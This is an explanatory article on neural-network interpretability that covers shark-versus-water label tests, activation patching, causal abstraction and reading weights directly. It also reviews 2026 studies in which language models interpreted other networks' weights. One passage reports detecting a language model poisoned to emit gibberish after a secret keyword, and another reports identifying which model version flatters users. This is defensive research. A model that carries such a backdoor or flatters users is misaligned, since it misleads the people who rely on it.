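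They list three assumptions that a picture of what activates a neuron can encourage: that the picture is typical of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. An example they take from Huszár shows how the first assumption can fail. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may end up with a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the neuron responds to.

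To test a reading, one needs inputs on which it disagrees with other plausible readings. Suppose a row is dark for every photograph of a shark. The neuron may respond to sharks, or to the blue water around them:

| New photograph | If the neuron responds to sharks | If it responds to blue water |
|---|---|---|
| Shark in blue water | active | active |
| Shark on the deck of a boat | active | silent |
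| Blue water without a shark | silent | active |
| Dog on grass | silent | silent |

Photographs of a shark on a deck and of empty water can help show whether a neuron responds to sharks or to the sea, but an ordinary test set may contain few of either. More photographs of sharks in the sea would not help, because both readings predict that the neuron will respond to them.

It helps to write down a numerical prediction before testing a label, for instance that the activation will exceed 5 for at least nine out of ten sharks out of water. Otherwise, the reader can respond to a failure by changing the label to "sharks, except on boats", and no result will ever count against it. Even if a label passes *n* random tests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 10% for thirty tests.

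These tests can support a claim about a feature, but they can't show that the network uses the feature. Researchers have to change something inside the network to show that.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Silencing a neuron is the simplest such change, but it may force the neuron to a value it never normally has. This misled the solvers of Casper's challenge at first. **Activation patching** uses a value from a real run instead. In the difference network, the plot suggests that *g*₁ tells the network that only the first input is on. We can test this in three steps:

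1. Run the network on (1, 0) and record the activation of *g*₁, which is 1.
2. Run it on (0, 0) and record the output, which is 0.
3. Run it on (0, 0) again, but overwrite *g*₁ with the recorded 1, leave *g*₂ at 0, and let the network calculate the rest. The output is now 1 + 0 = 1.

Changing *g*₁ alone changed the output. We can also copy in the opposite direction by giving *g*₁ its value for (0, 0) while the network runs on (1, 0), and the output then falls from 1 to 0. Patching an idle neuron with the same row in the plot would not have changed the output in either case, so patching can distinguish neurons that look identical in the heatmap.

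The result depends on which two inputs we choose. There are 12 ways to copy *g*₁ from one of the four inputs to another, and in six of them its value is 0 in both runs, so the copy changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only those six would conclude that *g*₁ does nothing.

Copying can also put the network into a state that no input produces. If we run it on (0, 1) and copy *g*₁ from (1, 0), both hidden neurons are active and the output is 2. Each neuron's value occurs on some input, but the two never occur together, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ can't both be positive. The output of 2 is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally works.

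In larger networks, the two inputs usually differ in many ways. If one photograph shows a cat on grass and the other a dog on sand, copying an activation may transfer information about the grass as well as the cat. Pairs that differ only in the feature under test are safer. If the neuron has copies or a backup, patching it alone can have as little effect as silencing it alone.

### Comparing the network with an algorithm

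A mechanism claim describes several steps, so one successful patch can't establish it. **Causal abstraction** tests the whole description by asking whether a simpler algorithm responds to changes in the same way as the network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the conditions. The researcher assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm, together with a rule that translates the group's activations into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no group. Then, for every permitted change,

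translation of (the network after the change) = the algorithm after the matching change

So it must make no difference whether one changes the network and then translates, or translates and then changes the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm for four binary inputs. It checks whether *x*₁ equals *x*₂, then whether *x*₃ equals *x*₄, and finally whether these two checks gave the same answer. The network that carries it out has four neurons in its first layer:

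- ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

Each pair of neurons is the hidden layer of the difference network. If both neurons in a pair have the same activation, under the rule this means "equal". With suitable weights in the later layers, the output is zero when the two checks agree and positive when they don't.

In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first two numbers differ and the last two are equal, so the checks disagree. We can then replace the activations of the first pair of neurons with those from a run on (0, 0, 1, 0), in which the first two numbers are equal. If the network follows the algorithm, both checks should now indicate equality and the output should fall to zero, and it does. Copying both neurons together also avoids the impossible state in which both are active.

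The method can rule out an algorithm even when that algorithm always gives the right answer. Another way to solve this task is to compare *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄, then check whether those answers agree. Both algorithms output "agree" exactly when an even number of inputs are on, so their outputs match on all 16 input patterns. But no neuron in the first layer is active for either (0, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0, 0), and *x*₁ equals *x*₃ only in the first pattern. No group of neurons in that layer can therefore encode whether *x*₁ equals *x*₃, so the rival algorithm does not describe this network.

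The main weakness is that researchers are free to choose the translation rule. If the group can be an entire layer and the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, one could claim that the first layer of a deep XOR network "holds the XOR answer" even if it merely copies the two inputs and later layers compute XOR, because the rule itself can compute XOR from the copied inputs. Every test would still succeed, since copying the whole layer from another run gives the output for that run's input, as the claim predicts.

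Philosophers faced the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, trivial claims will be accepted. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

They also give a subtler example, in which a system has one variable for the first comparison and another for the final answer, but none for the second comparison. The first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison, so renaming the variables gives exactly the algorithm with two separate comparisons. This is much like rotating a linear layer, where different rows describe the same activations.

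Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. A researcher can limit the translation in advance, for example to a threshold on one neuron or a weighted sum of a few, and then test it on inputs that were not used to find it. The match will rarely be perfect in a trained network. A wrong algorithm may also match fairly well, as the clock formula did in a network better described by the pizza algorithm, so a score is more informative when the researcher also reports the best rival algorithm's score.

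### Reading weights instead of activations

A network's weights can show how it uses a neuron, even without running the network. In the sum network, *h*₂ has an outgoing weight of −2, so it lowers the output. *Paper Summary*, a page by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

Large models are much harder to read this way. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, reports that helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude, so reading only the largest weights can miss important parts of the mechanism. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied a sparse transformer, which is designed to use few connections. They found a single short description of a weight's use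 in 12 to 31% of cases.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab reported that a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read the weights of other networks as plain text. Their *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* looks like a paper, but they class it as a blog post, as Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, notes. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, restates their results. Four of the eight experiments tested reading:

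| Networks | Size of each | What Astra had to find | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four game players | about 17,000 weights | the game | all four correct |
| Three image generators | 23,824 weights | the shape each one draws | all three correct, but described as outlines when the shapes were filled |
| Three small language models | 7.2 million parameters | the training language and the attention heads that copy earlier text | language correct in 6 of 6 attempts, heads correct in all three |
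| Pairs of versions of Gemma 3 | 270 million parameters | which version flatters the user | 0 of 4 attempts from weights alone; all three pairs when Astra could also see attention patterns |

In the other experiments, Astra repaired networks or wrote new ones. The largest network it edited was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion weights. According to a critique cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), Astra could use Python in all the experiments on language models, so only three of the eight experiments relied on raw weights alone.

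Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the game experiment. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But people could see much of the answer too. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object at one position on a ten-by-ten board. Training leaves the small starting weights unchanged at positions where an object never appears. A heatmap of the size of the weights leaving each input therefore shows the layout of the game, such as the paddle along the bottom row in Breakout.

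Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than the layout by training networks on three games that the original experiment had not used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In a game about a falling asteroid, it described the movement almost exactly but never identified that a spaceship was firing the obstacles. In the third game, a shooter, it identified only once that two of the movement actions fired shots, and it gave that answer 64% confidence.

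Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gives a clearer example of a correct observation with a wrong label. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. In one trained on CIFAR-10, the model correctly identified two groups of outputs, which were vehicles and animals. After Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups, but it named their members by CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. In a classifier of satellite images, it identified a feature for dark green that favoured one output, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of trees. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, but they show why a label needs its own test even when the pattern is real.

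Kundu tested the same model on other networks, with three to five attempts for each in most experiments. It correctly identified all ten untrained networks. But when asked which language three small models had been trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, and only one of the three had learned from English text. The model did better than Astra on the Gemma pairs, picking the flattering version in all six runs when given the vocabulary.

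Size may also matter. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. This seems to conflict with its success on game-playing networks of 17,000 weights, unless the labelled board made those much easier to read.

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models, each with 190 million parameters. One had been poisoned to write gibberish after a secret keyword, but they told Astra only that one of the models was poisoned. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training, and in 7 out of 10 when it was added only at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or worked out what the poison did. An activation plot can likewise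 show a difference without explaining it.

These replications also give some idea of how practice has changed since Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable claims. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and included untrained networks. Ahmed set most of the scoring criteria in advance. According to Kundu, the original post ran most of its tests one to four times and stated no grading rules or controls, though Goworek and colleagues credit it with the shuffled-weights control. Some researchers now take these precautions, but a striking demonstration can still be published without them, leaving others to add them afterwards.

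Networks written by language models could help test human readers of plots too. Astra's network for Breakout uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and it came with a description of its design. Two language models independently translated the weights into short programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tried. Researchers could show people a heatmap of this network's activations and test whether they recover the known strategy. They would still need to show that the result holds for ordinarily trained networks, which spread their calculations over far more weights.

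### What the checks cost

Some checks need only the activations already in the plot, while others require new data, new runs or new networks. The number of ablations grows quickly when neurons are tested in groups. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, silencing each neuron alone takes 1,000 ablations, but silencing every pair takes 499,500.

| Misreading | Check that exposes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise looks like a class pattern | line-up with shuffled labels | 19 extra plots and a reader who has not seen the real one |
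| An average looks like a typical response | per-input plot or distribution | more space, no new runs |
| A pattern looks learned when random weights also produce it | the same plot for untrained copies | new runs, no training |
| A label fits only the plotted inputs | written prediction, tested where rival labels disagree | finding or making unusual inputs |
| A bright or selective row looks important | silencing or patching, alone and in groups | at least one new run per neuron and input, many more for groups |
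| A plausible story looks like the algorithm | causal abstraction, with rival algorithms | an exact algorithm, a fixed translation rule and many patched runs |
| One network's neurons look necessary for the task | training with other seeds | a full training run for each seed |
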